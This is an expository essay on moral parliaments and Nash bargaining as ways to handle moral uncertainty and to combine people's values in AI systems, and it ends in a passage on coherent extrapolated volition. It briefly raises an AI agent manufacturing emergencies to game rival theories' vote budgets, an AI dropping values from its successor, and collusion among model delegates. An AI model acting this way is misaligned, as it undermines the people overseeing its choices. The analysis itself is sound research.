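Newberry and Ord's main example is Kira, who must choose between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She divides her credence among four moral views. Human Welfare counts only people, Vertebrate Welfare also counts pigs but not clams, Animal Welfare counts people, pigs and clams, and No Pork forbids eating pork. Kira would enjoy the pie most and the curry least.

The paper specifies which dishes each view permits but doesn't give scores, so the scores below are illustrative. Zero marks a permitted dish, and more negative numbers mark worse choices.

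| View | Credence | Pork pie | Linguine with clams | Lentil curry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare | 40% | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Vertebrate Welfare | 30% | −30 | 0 | −1 |
| Animal Welfare | 10% | −30 | −20 | 0 |
| No Pork | 20% | −50 | 0 | 0 |
| Average weighted by credence | | −22 | −2.4 | −1.1 |

If Kira follows her favourite theory, she eats the pie, although she has 60% credence that this is wrong. If she follows her favourite option, the dish most likely to be permissible, she eats the linguine, which has a 50% chance, compared with 40% for the pie and 30% for the curry. Neither method accounts for how bad a mistake would be.

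A third method is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which means scoring each option under each theory, weighting the scores by credence, and picking the option with the highest average. With these scores the curry wins. But if the linguine scored −5 under Animal Welfare instead of −20, its average would rise to −0.9 and it would win. Kira therefore needs to know how bad a dead clam is under one theory compared with a duller dinner under another, and philosophers have no accepted way of working this out.

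In the parliament, the four views have 40, 30, 10 and 20 delegates. If No Pork's delegates, who don't mind which of the other dishes wins, would vote for the curry, then without a deal the delegates expect a lottery with a 40% chance of pie, 30% of linguine and 30% of curry. The expected score from this lottery is −12.3 for Vertebrate Welfare, −18 for Animal Welfare and −20 for No Pork, each by its own scores. If the curry were certain, none of these three views would score it below −1.

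The exception is Human Welfare, which can expect −0.9 from the lottery but would get −2 from the curry. Its delegates will want something in return for accepting the curry, perhaps a dessert that Kira loves or support on another motion, and the other delegates have good reason to offer it. The linguine would be easier for the Human Welfare and Vertebrate Welfare delegates to accept, but the Animal Welfare delegates object to it almost as strongly as to the pie, and should give up a lot elsewhere to prevent it. Newberry and Ord don't model the negotiation, but they conclude that the curry is the most plausible result because nobody strongly objects to it.

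### Fanaticism and compromise

The parliament avoids a problem with following a favourite theory. Suppose someone has 10% credence in egoism and 90% in utilitarianism, split equally among ten versions. Egoism is then their favourite theory, because each version of utilitarianism has only 9%. In a parliament, the 90 utilitarian delegates can vote together whenever their versions agree.

It also resists fanaticism, in which a theory with very little credence determines the choice because it assigns enormous stakes. Suppose Kira has 0.1% credence in a theory that killing an insect is as bad as killing a person, and it scores the curry −1,000,000 because insects died in the lentil harvest. This lowers the curry's expected choiceworthiness by 1,000, which outweighs every other score in the table. In a parliament of 1,000, the theory would have one delegate, however extreme its scores were.

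Newberry and Ord also argue that the parliament is better at finding compromises. Suppose two theories have 50% credence each. Option A scores 10 on the first theory and 1 on the second, option B scores the reverse, and a compromise scores 8 on both. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness selects the compromise, by 8 to 5.5. But if the second theory's scores use a scale ten times as large, B wins by 50.5 to 44, although neither theory's preferences have changed. The parliament picks the compromise on either scale, because each theory's delegates compare it only with their own prospects in the lottery.

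They also suggest that a parliament could choose compromises that maximizing expected choiceworthiness would never select, such as one worth 5 to each side. The pretend lottery alone doesn't lead to this compromise, because the lottery is worth 5.5 on average to each side, and delegates who care only about averages would reject a guaranteed 5.

### Cycles, split votes and the size of the agenda

If the delegates don't reach a deal, the pie wins with 40 votes against 30 for each of the other two dishes, although 60 delegates strongly object to it. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, raises this problem. The delegates expect a lottery, in which the pie has a 40% chance however the other 60 divide their votes between the other dishes, so those 60 see no need to unite behind one dish. One reply is to use a different voting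 method. For example, the pie would lose a run-off between the top two dishes by 60 to 40.

The same discussion includes a case with a single decision and no other votes to trade. Delegates for a theory with 51% credence slightly prefer option A, while delegates for a theory with 49% credence consider A a catastrophe, and A wins. Some participants suggested that delegates should negotiate before they know which decisions will come up, so that each side could insure itself against its worst outcomes.

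Majority cycles can also arise when moral theories vote, and Newberry and Ord regard them as a major theoretical defect. If three equally plausible theories produce majorities for A over B, B over C and C over A, someone who follows the majority and starts with C would pay a little to switch to B, again to switch to A, and a third time to get C back.

They reply that this is almost unavoidable for any approach that avoids fanaticism. They cite Nick Beckstead's result that, under uncertainty about facts, every approach either lets tiny chances of huge stakes dominate, is too timid about taking risks, or allows cycles. They expect the same to hold for moral uncertainty.

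Separate votes can also leave every theory worse off. Suppose each of three proposals is worth +1 to two of the theories and −10 to the third, and a different theory loses each time. Each proposal passes by two to one, but all three together leave every theory with a net score of −8. If the parliament voted on the three proposals as a package, every delegate would reject it.

Combining decisions into packages solves this, but the number of packages soon becomes unmanageable. Ten yes-or-no decisions allow 1,024 packages, and thirty allow more than a billion. At the extreme, the parliament would meet once to make every decision in a person's life. Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense to choose which decisions the parliament considers, which is reasonable advice for a person but hard to program into an AI.

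The procedure is incomplete in other ways. Bostrom wanted to forbid blackmail between delegates, but he had no full definition of it and no rule for setting the agenda. Newberry and Ord admit that completing the design may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government. They see this as a challenge rather than a fatal objection, and point out that the rival methods are also parliaments with different rules. Following a favourite theory gives all power to the largest party, following a favourite option has delegates vote for every option they accept (approval voting), and expected choiceworthiness has them score each option.

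### Building the parliament into an AI

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) suggests that an AI could simulate a moral parliament to decide how to act. It first describes the members as stakeholders with different values, and then as delegates for moral theories, with seats allotted according to how likely each theory is to be true. In its example, utilitarian delegates might want to replace humanity, but Kantian delegates would firmly oppose them. The paper predicts that such a parliament would make catastrophe less likely but not rule it out.

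In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) replaced negotiation with a budget of votes. Each theory got the same number to spend over a series of decisions, and its credence determined how much its votes counted. They trained a separate agent to spend each theory's budget, and tested the method in simple simulated worlds based on trolley problems. An agent whose theory had little at stake had no reason to spend fewer votes than usual, and a compromise that was no theory's first choice couldn't win. They also worried that an agent might learn to create emergencies for rival theories so that the rivals' agents would use up their votes, but they didn't test this.

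Their second method rules out tactical voting. It divides each theory's scores by how much they usually vary, weights the results by credence, and adds them up. If Kira measured this variation for the dinner decision alone, she would get the linguine, because Human Welfare's mild preferences would count as much as No Pork's absolute ban. Ecoffet and Lehman measure it over all the situations the AI may meet, so one decision can matter much more than another under the same theory.

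A parliament inside an AI could also vote to remove some of its own members. The LessWrong discussion describes an AI that is building a more powerful successor and could leave out some of its present values. If A, B and C had 60, 36 and 4 delegates, A and B could vote 96 to 4 to exclude C, and A could later exclude B. If C's delegates represented reformers, the reformers' view would permanently lose its influence, no matter how many people came to share it. Participants in two workshops had failed to find a voting system that reliably prevented this. Another participant suggested that delegates could promise in advance never to exclude anyone, but those who expected to be in the winning bloc might refuse.

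### A parliament that needs near-agreement

Dale and Saad propose a parliament for a different reason. They worry that a capable AI could come across an argument that its values are mistaken, such as the evolutionary one mentioned earlier, and then do something terrible. They would give power to a group of AIs with very different outlooks and let the group act only when agreement is high. An argument that misleads one member may not convince the others, in which case the group would do nothing. Inaction is usually easier to correct than a harmful action.

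This is not a proportional rule. If the group needs full consensus, four members out of 100 can block any action but can't make the group take one. Corrupted participants could stop the AI from helping people, but couldn't direct it to hurt anyone. Reformers could veto a new wrong, but an existing one, such as the slave trade in 1787, would continue unless everyone agreed to end it. Dale and Saad accept that the approach loses much of its appeal where inaction is dangerous, as in motorway driving.

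The paper outlines a test without running it. Three copies of GPT-4 would adopt different moral outlooks and receive made-up evidence that evolution alone explains the belief that early death is bad. They would then vote on whether to kill a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person was fictional. At least one vote against the killing would count as a pass.

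If each member had a 10% chance of voting for the killing, and their errors were independent, all three would do so once in 1,000 votes. Three copies of one model probably share many errors, so the true rate could be much closer to one in ten. Dale and Saad suggest making members more diverse by varying their design or training data. They also consider having members vote without discussion, because discussion could lead to groupthink or collusion. But then members couldn't bargain, which Newberry and Ord rely on to find compromises.

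### The same delegates under different rules

The *Moral Parliament Tool*, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities built for charitable donors, shows how much the result depends on the aggregation rule. Users choose moral views and give each one delegates. The tool scores 19 hypothetical projects by how well they promote what matters under each view, then divides a budget between them.

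Rethink Priorities tried it with a parliament meant to resemble the effective altruism community, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Using a 2019 survey, they gave about two thirds of the seats to versions of utilitarianism. They kept the delegates and projects the same and changed the rule.

| Rule | Where the money went |
|---|---|
| Favourite theory | Projects against global catastrophes |
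| Expected choiceworthiness | Shrimp welfare and AI risk |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare only |
| Approval voting | A mix of causes |
| Each view spends its own share | The widest mix |
| Nash bargaining, a formula for deals between the views | Almost the same as the row above |

None of these runs used the pretend lottery. The results also depended heavily on uncertain facts. In a separate run, raising the assumed benefits of one project tenfold turned it from a poor choice into a favourite under expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining, but not under approval voting. So a developer who measures everyone's share accurately still settles only part of what the AI will do.

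### Language models as delegates

Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler designed a parliament of language models in which each delegate writes an answer, revises the others' answers and scores the results, but they tested only the scoring. After seeing 40 examples, Claude, Bard and ChatGPT each scored 20 new answers from the standpoints of duty-based ethics, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. The total squared error of these scores was on average 57% lower than when the same models gave one overall score without examples. A single score can't match three different targets, so the comparison provides little evidence about parliaments. The design picks the answer with the highest credence-weighted score, which makes it a form of expected choiceworthiness.

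Later experiments tested discussion between models. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), pairs of models debated each of 1,000 everyday dilemmas for up to four rounds. The dilemmas came from a forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong.

| Pair | Agreed at once | Agreed later | Never agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | 24.5% | 9.4% |
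| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.0% | 38.5% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.6% | 29.0% | 17.4% |

Under a consensus rule like Dale and Saad's, even these two-member parliaments would have failed to act on 9% to 17% of fairly ordinary questions. The later agreements came from models changing their verdicts, not from compromises in which both kept their views.

Discussion can also change what the delegates stand for. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) compared the moral ratings models gave when reflecting alone with those they gave privately after a group discussion, and found the ratings after discussion more utilitarian. If a parliament gives a duty-based theory delegates in proportion to its credence, and discussion turns them into utilitarians, the theory loses its share of the vote.

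In *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025), models read profiles of people and voted yes or no on policies for them. Some models voted differently as trustees, who put a person's long-term interests first, than as delegates. A trustee might correct a vote distorted by flattery, but could just as easily overrule a reformer. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) moves even further from proportional influence by combining several models' judgments into a consensus and adjusting the models that depart from it.

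Work from 2026 has mostly used simpler rules. *MET* (2026) gives a model a list of ways to handle moral uncertainty, including choosing the most probable answer, the option with the highest expected value or the least harmful outcome. The list does not include a parliament.

*Accounting for Context* (2026) proves that many ways of combining moral views can override a unanimous preference when credences depend on context. Suppose one theory scores option X at 10 and Y at 9, and another scores X at 2 and Y at 1, so both prefer X. If the first theory has 20% credence in the context where X arises and 80% in the context where Y arises, and the second has the rest, then X averages 3.6 and Y averages 7.4, so Y wins. A parliament could make the same mistake if it changed the number of delegates from one option to the next.

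None of these experiments tested the full procedure of seating delegates by credence, letting them trade votes, and then using the pretend lottery.

### When the delegates stand for people

Steingrüber and Baum treat disagreement between people and disagreement between moral theories as two reasons for the same uncertainty about what an AI should do. But giving delegates to groups of people is different from giving them to theories, because a headcount measures how many people hold a view rather than how plausible Kira finds it. If Kira thinks a view is worthless, she gives it no credence and it gets no delegates. Under a headcount, any view held by 4% of the population gets 4% of the seats, whether it is wise or corrupt. Allocating seats by Kira's credences therefore screens out some views that a headcount would let in, but only as well as her moral judgment allows.

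The pretend lottery also stops working when the delegates are real people. Kira can imagine delegates who don't know how the parliament really decides, but real ones would find out, as Newberry and Ord acknowledge. A group with 60% of the votes would then stop making concessions. An AI developer could simulate uninformed delegates on people's behalf, or hold a real lottery and accept that C will sometimes win.

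People can also lie about what they want. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* quotes the philosopher William MacAskill's point that a theory's preferences can't be hidden, so a person who misstated them would only be deceiving themselves. The supplement expresses less certainty about how much openness and goodwill to expect within a group. It also raises the question of whether a parliament should allow extortion between views and, if not, how to forbid it.

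The choice of rule can give extreme preferences a lot of power. In another use of the tool, Rethink Priorities considers people who value saving lives so highly that they may refuse to trade lives for any amount of income. These people have very little influence under a rule that takes the median of everyone's values, but could have much more under expected choiceworthiness. Reformers might welcome the extra influence, since they often care intensely about one wrong, but corrupted participants can care just as intensely and could gain it too.

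The most important difference between a parliament of people and a parliament of moral theories is that people may want to hurt each other. One person's moral theories can disagree sharply, but frustrating one is rarely a goal of another. A population will include some harm-seeking participants, corrupted people who want others to suffer for its own sake. Newberry and Ord count it as an advantage that every side has a reason to make concessions to small groups whose preferred option it would hate, but this becomes dangerous when some participants are harm-seeking.

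In the earlier example, A's delegates would give up at most 0.032 for C's votes, because they valued C's option at 0. If C wants something so cruel that A's delegates value it at −100, removing a 4% chance of it is worth 4.03 to them, about four times as much as winning the whole vote. A group with 4% of the votes could then demand almost anything on other matters. Reformers would rarely have this power, because their aims seldom horrify everyone else so much.

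A developer could exclude such options from the start. Wu and Bodhwani advise anyone who sets these limits to report who defined them and whether they silence some groups more than others. In the 1780s, that would have meant asking whether the slave traders on the panel had ruled out abolition as an attack on their property.

Forbidding threats is a narrower remedy. In *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, Eliezer Yudkowsky comments that no delegate should threaten to adopt an extremely negative policy just to gain leverage. A ban on threats would stop people who only pretend to want something cruel, but not participants who sincerely want to cause harm and vote for it.

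## Bargaining among moral views over resources and issues

Newberry and Ord want a moral parliament's delegates to make deals, but they don't work out which deals the delegates would reach. John Nash published a bargaining formula for this in 1950, which applies when everyone can gain from an agreement but they prefer different ones. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, used it for a person unsure which of several moral theories is right. Other writers would like an AI to strike such a bargain on everyone's behalf.

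### Nash's formula

The formula compares each possible deal with the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. In the weighted version that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use, the parties choose the outcome with the highest value of

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × …

Here u is how much a party values the outcome, d is how much it values the disagreement point, and p is its share. No party accepts a deal that leaves it worse off than disagreement would. Nash's original version has no shares and multiplies the gains.

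Multiplying the parties' gains favours even splits. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, one deal gives two parties gains of 4 each and another gives them 2 and 6. Both deals total 8, but the even one has the higher product, 16 against 12.

A party also can't gain influence by using bigger numbers. If C multiplied all its scores by 1,000, every deal's product would grow by the same factor, so the same deal would win. This removes one source of the fanaticism that affects maximising expected choiceworthiness.

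How finely somebody divides the theories doesn't matter either. Two identical views with 2% each have the same effect as one view with 4%, because x^0.02 × x^0.02 = x^0.04.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show how the formula leads to compromises. Suppose each of two theories values its own favourite option at 1 and the other's at 0, and both value a third option at 0.7 and failing to agree at 0. The formula selects the third option whenever both theories have between 30% and 70% of the credence. If one theory had only 4%, the formula would select a lottery with an 87% chance of the other theory's favourite and a 13% chance of the compromise.

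### Dividing one budget

Suppose views A, B and C, with 60%, 36% and 4% support, have to divide a budget. Each cares only about the money it receives, values every dollar equally, and gets nothing if they fail to agree. If x is the fraction of the budget a view receives, the formula maximises

x_A^0.60 × x_B^0.36 × x_C^0.04.

It is easier to work with the logarithm, which has its maximum at the same place:

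0.60 ln x_A + 0.36 ln x_B + 0.04 ln x_C.

Moving a little money from A to C adds 0.04/x_C to this total for each unit moved and takes away 0.60/x_A. At the maximum, no such move can help, so

0.60/x_A = 0.36/x_B = 0.04/x_C.

The three fractions must add up to 1, which is only possible if each ratio equals 1. A therefore gets 60% of the money, B 36% and C 4%.

This depends on every dollar being worth the same to the view that receives it. Lloyd points out in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* that the formula often departs from proportional shares when dollars vary in value. Suppose a donor has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. If the first theory's value grows only with the square root of the money it receives, its exponent effectively falls from 0.6 to 0.3. Global health then gets 0.3/(0.3 + 0.4) of the budget,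 or about 43%, instead of 60%. In the three-way split, C would get about 2% instead of 4% if its value grew in the same way.

Kaczmarek and colleagues guarantee proportional giving in another way, by treating each theory as the owner of its share of the donor's money. Plant, one of the co-authors, had outlined this approach earlier in *Wheeling and dealing* (2022). If the theories make no deal, each spends its own money, so the proportional split is the disagreement point. The theories depart from it only when a deal benefits them.

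They compare this with maximising expected choiceworthiness, using the example of Jane, who is giving away her fortune. Jane has 60% credence in a theory on which deworming children is five times as valuable per dollar as soup kitchens, and 40% in a theory on which the reverse is true. Every dollar she moves to deworming raises the expected value of her giving, so under this rule she should give it all to deworming, even though she thinks there's a 40% chance that soup kitchens are better.

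Splitting the money can also waste it. In a second case, Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism, which favours creating happy people, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is wrong. The first theory supports funding fertility treatment and the second supports funding contraception, so if each got half the money, the effects would cancel out. Bed nets against malaria score 3 under both theories, on a scale where each theory's top-ranked charity scores 10. If Jane gives everything to bed nets, each theory gains 3 over the disagreement point, and the product of the gains is 9, the highest possible.

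Some choices can't be divided, such as whether to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others. Kaczmarek and colleagues offer two versions of their theory for these cases. The first holds a real lottery in which each view's chance of winning equals its credence. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible, and another finds it wildly unattractive. The second uses a pretend lottery, like Newberry and Ord's, and picks the option most likely to win after any deals. This second version amounts to majority rule if C has nothing to trade.

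Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have a related objection to the formula itself. When values are linear, it ranks dividing a budget 96 to 4 no higher than a lottery with a 4% chance of giving C everything. They doubt that people who like to split their donations would be just as happy with a lottery for the whole sum. The choice between a split and a lottery matters more if C's members are corrupted participants, because a small share limits what they can do, while a lottery could give them the entire budget.

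### Trading one issue for another

Parties can gain more from bargaining when they care most about different issues. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She finds two moral theories equally plausible. Utilitarianism slightly favors killing the one person and strongly favors giving the money to reduce extinction risk. Common-sense morality slightly favors giving it to homeless people and strongly favors not killing.

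If Jenny applies the formula to each choice separately, the result is a coin toss for each. If she treats them as one decision, she can follow each theory on the issue to which it gives the most weight, so she lets the two die and funds work on extinction. This outcome scores 9 under each theory, on a scale where the theory's ideal outcome scores 10.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that the answer depends on how many choices Jenny considers together, and they think any grouping short of a whole lifetime is arbitrary. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that Jenny should include whatever plans she can decide on now. An AI might be able to settle thousands of questions together, which would allow more trades but make the bargain much harder to check.

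In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. The version of their paper published in 2024 is more favourable to bargaining and, as quoted by Kaczmarek and colleagues, describes it as neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

A simple calculation, not taken from any of these papers, shows how trade could affect a small minority. Suppose two parties can divide control of each of two issues. The supporters of A and B, 96% of the population, agree about both issues and bargain as one party. They value full control of issue one at 9 and of issue two at 1. C's supporters, the other 4%, value full control of issue one at 1 and of issue two at 9. Values are linear in the share of control, and everyone gets zero if bargaining fails.

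The best deals leave issue one to the 96% and give C some fraction y of issue two. The 96% then get 10 − y and C gets 9y, so the formula maximises

(10 − y)^0.96 × (9y)^0.04.

At the maximum, 0.04/y = 0.96/(10 − y), which gives y = 0.4. C gets 40% of the issue it cares about most, which is ten times its share of the population. The others lose 0.4 out of a possible 10, or 4%.

If the parties had split each issue 96 to 4 instead, the larger group would still have got 9.6, but C would have got 0.4 rather than 3.6. Trading therefore gives C nine times as much without leaving anyone else worse off. Such a trade would have suited the British abolitionists.

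### When the minority wants to do harm

Now suppose C's members are harm-seeking. Let k be how much the other 96% would lose if C got all the harm it asks for, and let h be the fraction of that harm C gets. The others then get 10 − kh. By the same steps as before, kh = 0.4, so C gets 0.4/k of what it wants.

| Cost to the others of everything C asks for (k) | How much of it C gets | Loss to the others |
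|---|---|---|
| 0.4 or less | All of it | 4% or less |
| 1 | 40% | 4% |
| 10 | 4% | 4% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 4% |

This protects people better than turn-taking, which gives C one decision in 25 no matter how much damage that decision does. Under the formula, the worse a harm is for other people, the less of it C can get.

But reformers bargain on the same terms. If the rest of the population would lose 10 points by ending a profitable wrong, reformers get only 4% of what they ask for. They do well when other people would lose little from the change they want.

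Harms also count in the bargain only if the parties care about them. If C wants to hurt animals, or people who have no part in the bargain, and the other 96% hardly mind, k could be below 0.4 and C would get everything it wants. Enslaved people in the colonies would have been in this position in a bargain among the British public in 1787.

The 4% limit also assumes that the 96% share the harm as a group. Suppose the harm falls on one of them, who has 1% of the weight, and nobody else minds. The formula then balances C's 4% against the victim's 1%, and the victim loses four fifths of everything they had. The average loss among the 96% would still be under 1%.

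### How the disagreement point changes the result

These results depend on the assumption that everyone gets zero if bargaining fails. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that when the parties are only theories in one person's head, there is no obvious fact about what would happen without a deal. The possibilities they list include the worst available result for each theory, a lottery among the theories' favourites, and doing nothing.

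In the two-issue example, different disagreement points give C very different amounts:

| If bargaining fails | Weights in the formula | C's part of issue two | Loss to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets zero | By share | 40% | 4% |
| Each side controls its share of both issues | By share | 6% | 0.6% |
| Each side controls its share of both issues | Equal | 22% | 2.2% |
| C gets zero and the others get −10 | By share | 80% | 8% |

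In the second row, C's small size counts against it twice, once in what it owns and again in its weight. Kaczmarek and colleagues avoid this by using Nash's original version with equal weights, as in the third row. But the result then depends on how many parties there are. If A and B bargained as separate parties, C's share would fall from 22% to 16%, even though nobody's values had changed.

The last row shows what a threat could achieve. When C gets zero without a deal, it can make the others give up 4% of the gap between their best outcome and the disagreement point. By threatening to do 10 points of damage if talks fail, C doubles this gap and therefore its gain.

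Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe the same weakness when discussing fanaticism. Even a theory with 1% credence can determine the choice if a breakdown in bargaining would be disastrous according to the main theory but hardly matter according to the 1% theory.

The result also depends on values being linear. If C's satisfaction grew only with the square root of what it won, its share of issue two in the first row would be 20% instead of 40%.

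### Whether people judge compromises by sums or products

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested whether ordinary people's idea of a good compromise is closer to adding up gains or multiplying them. They asked American adults to choose among three proposals from a local health department that would each affect three equal-sized groups.

For example, one proposal might cut the average cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the other two, while another cuts it by $51 for all three. The first has the higher sum of savings (203 against 153), but the second has the higher product (132,651 against 10,201).

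Some participants saw only the numbers. Others also saw a chart whose areas represented the sums, a chart whose volumes represented the products, or both. Each condition had 102 participants. The table shows their choices when the sum and the product favoured different proposals.

| What participants saw | Chose the highest product | Chose the highest sum |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 116 of 216 (54%) | 37 of 216 (17%) |
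| Numbers and the area chart | 165 of 216 (76%) | 26 of 216 (12%) |

The result in the second row is surprising because the area chart should have made the sum more attractive. Participants also preferred the product to a rule based only on the worst-off group and to sums with a penalty for inequality.

The results with numbers alone are harder to interpret. When the sum and the product favoured the same proposal, only 42% of responses without a chart picked it, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. Many of these participants may have found the arithmetic too hard.

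The main comparison also provides little evidence about small minorities, since the three groups were the same size. Every proposal helped every group at least slightly, so participants never had to decide how much to concede to people who wanted to hurt others. The study supports multiplying gains, but it doesn't show that people would accept the weights or disagreement points that determine what a 4% minority gets.

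GPT-4, a 2023 model, also preferred the product when the two rules disagreed, but when they agreed, it often did no better than chance at choosing the proposal both favoured.

Moore and colleagues then checked how often choosing sums or products would change the answer in existing data. It did so in 89 of 12,600 cases from the Moral Machine (0.7%) and 1,521 of 98,694 from a collection of everyday moral dilemmas (1.5%). In scenarios with randomly generated numbers, the two rules differed about 17% of the time.

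### Deep Democracy

John (2025), in *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, proposes something like a bargain among everyone's values. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. John wants it to follow a process that responds to everything each person values and how much they value it, so that even people with very unusual values keep some influence on the future. John names bargaining theory and quadratic voting, in which each extra vote on an issue uses more of a voter's credits than the last, as attempts at this ideal.

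John's argument is for people who might like an AGI to follow their own values but can't or won't bring that about, perhaps because they lack the power or think it wrong to impose their values on everybody. They may also fear that if everyone tries, the race to build AGI first will destroy much of what they care about. Sharing influence also protects against moral error, since the AGI would not be guided by a single mistaken view. And if a few things are vastly more valuable than everything else, a future that includes many people's values is likely to contain at least some of them.

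John counts it as an advantage that whatever a person cares about will have some place in the long-term future. This guarantee is valuable to reformers, but it also ensures some harm if any participants want to cause it, unless the process excludes their aims or requires them to give up too much in exchange.

Critics say that the proposal is close to good by definition. Few people would object to a process that responds fully to everybody's values, but any real system has to make trade-offs, and people disagree about those. Including everyone is also a moral choice, so a developer who builds such a system is still acting on their own values.

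A more technical objection concerns the disagreement point, which is the outcome if the parties reach no deal. If that outcome is the status quo, people who like the status quo can refuse almost any deal. If it is that humanity has no future, anti-natalists can do the same.

Another problem with using the worst possible world as the disagreement point is that it reduces the influence of people who have the most to fear from that world. Suppose one group cares about suffering everywhere and another cares only about its own neighbourhood. Compared with the present, option X gives them gains of 2 and 10, while option Y gives them 4 and 6. Y has the higher product of gains, 24 against 20. Compared with the worst possible world, the gains might be 10,002 and 12 for X, and 10,004 and 8 for Y. X now wins easily, because the extra 2 that Y gives the first group is tiny relative to 10,000.

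Others doubt that an AGI needs a single set of values. AI companies mostly sell models that do what their users ask, and people already reach many compromises through trade. On this view, redistributing wealth might be a better way to give more people influence, because people with little money could then trade too. A defender of Deep Democracy could reply that trade doesn't settle every question, because some decisions, such as whether to permit a practice, apply to everyone.

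Someone who is very confident in a moral view may also prefer a small chance of getting everything they want over a guaranteed compromise. This temptation grows stronger the more power they already have.

### Trade between moral views in the long-term future

In *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 essay in the research organisation Forethought's Better Futures series, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill ask whether trade could produce an excellent future even if most people never agree about what is good. They suppose that a minority, perhaps as small as one person in a million, comes to hold the right moral view and wants to act on it.

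Such a minority could achieve a great deal if its aims required little sacrifice from others. For instance, most people may care little about the welfare of digital minds, but a few who care a lot could trade for better treatment. Two groups could also divide up space. Most people might want a pleasant, familiar kind of society, while a few might want as much happiness as possible. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted if the majority had the Milky Way and the minority had all the other reachable galaxies.

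Forethought expects smaller gains when both groups want as much as possible of different things. If each has its own idea of the best use for every galaxy, a compromise may do little more than divide the galaxies between them. Similar views can be especially hard to reconcile. Two people who worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

The result of Nash bargaining could also depend on when it happens. People today might settle for a comfortable life, which would take only a small share of the resources in a very rich future. Once they are rich, they may want ever more resources and be much harder to satisfy. This is a reason to bargain early, but an early bargain would also lock in reformers' current influence before they have had time to win people over.

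A temporary agreement might reduce this problem. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. Its example is Intelsat, an international satellite project whose members began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones five years later.

Majority rule could prevent trade altogether by banning what a minority values most. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the present-day example of MDMA, which most rich countries prohibit even though some people value it highly and it arguably does little social harm.

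They worry most about threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob pays her. Bob is worse off whether he pays or refuses. Suppose carrying out such threats takes 1% of all resources. If good and bad count equally, this lowers the value of the future by about two percentage points. But if bad things count 100 times as much as good ones, the future becomes worse than nothing.

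Advanced AI might make contracts much easier to enforce, which would help honest trade. Forethought doubts that laws could reliably rule out threats, because it is hard to objectively distinguish a threat from a legitimate refusal to cooperate. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to people with fewer scruples, even if no threat were carried out.

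## Extrapolated volition with a parliament: how a few harm-seeking people could control the outcome

If everyone gets zero when bargaining fails, a small group can do only limited harm to everyone else. One of the best-known proposals for an AI that serves all of humanity used a different disagreement point, under which a few harm-seeking participants could control everything the AI did.

Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as a goal for an extremely advanced AI whose builders are very sure they can give it complicated goals, according to *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital. He doesn't recommend it for anyone's first attempt.

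### What people would want if they knew more

The AI would work out what each living person would want if they knew everything it knew, could think through all the arguments, and understood themselves perfectly. It would then do what most of these better-informed versions of people agreed on. In a simple case, a friend asks for orange juice, there is none in the fridge, and you bring lemonade because they would have asked for it if they had known. In a harder case, someone wants revenge on a rival family but would give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to a society.

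Yudkowsky wanted a method that would have been safe even for the ancient Greeks, who might have told an AI to maximise glorious deaths in battle. If the AI had instead followed what they would have wanted if they had known more, later generations would not have had that mistaken goal imposed on them.

If extrapolation worked, it could replace much of the persuasion that reformers do. A British merchant of 1787 who fully understood what happened on slave ships might have wanted the slave trade to end. Similarly, people who saw exactly how a chatbot's flattery had changed their minds might change them back. The rule for combining people's values would then matter less, because fewer people would disagree.

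Some disagreement would probably remain. Yudkowsky thinks the AI should not intervene when people's wishes conflict over something like pizza toppings. For conflicts it has to settle, the Arbital entry points to Bostrom's parliament, with delegates representing people instead of moral theories.

Yudkowsky hoped that this would protect what minorities care about most. Few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with superintelligent AI, so a small group that strongly objected could prevent it by using its influence on that issue. Animals would have no delegates, so the people who care about them would have to use up some of their own bargaining strength to protect them. Yudkowsky considers this fair because other people may not share their concern. The British abolitionists needed a system like this, in which a few people can concentrate their influence on one wrong.

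### Cederborg's objection

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), Thomas Cederborg argues that the same parliament would give far more power to people who want to hurt others. To isolate the problem, Cederborg assumes that the AI extrapolates everyone correctly and that every delegate represents their person perfectly. The delegates vote once, on what kind of successor AI to build.

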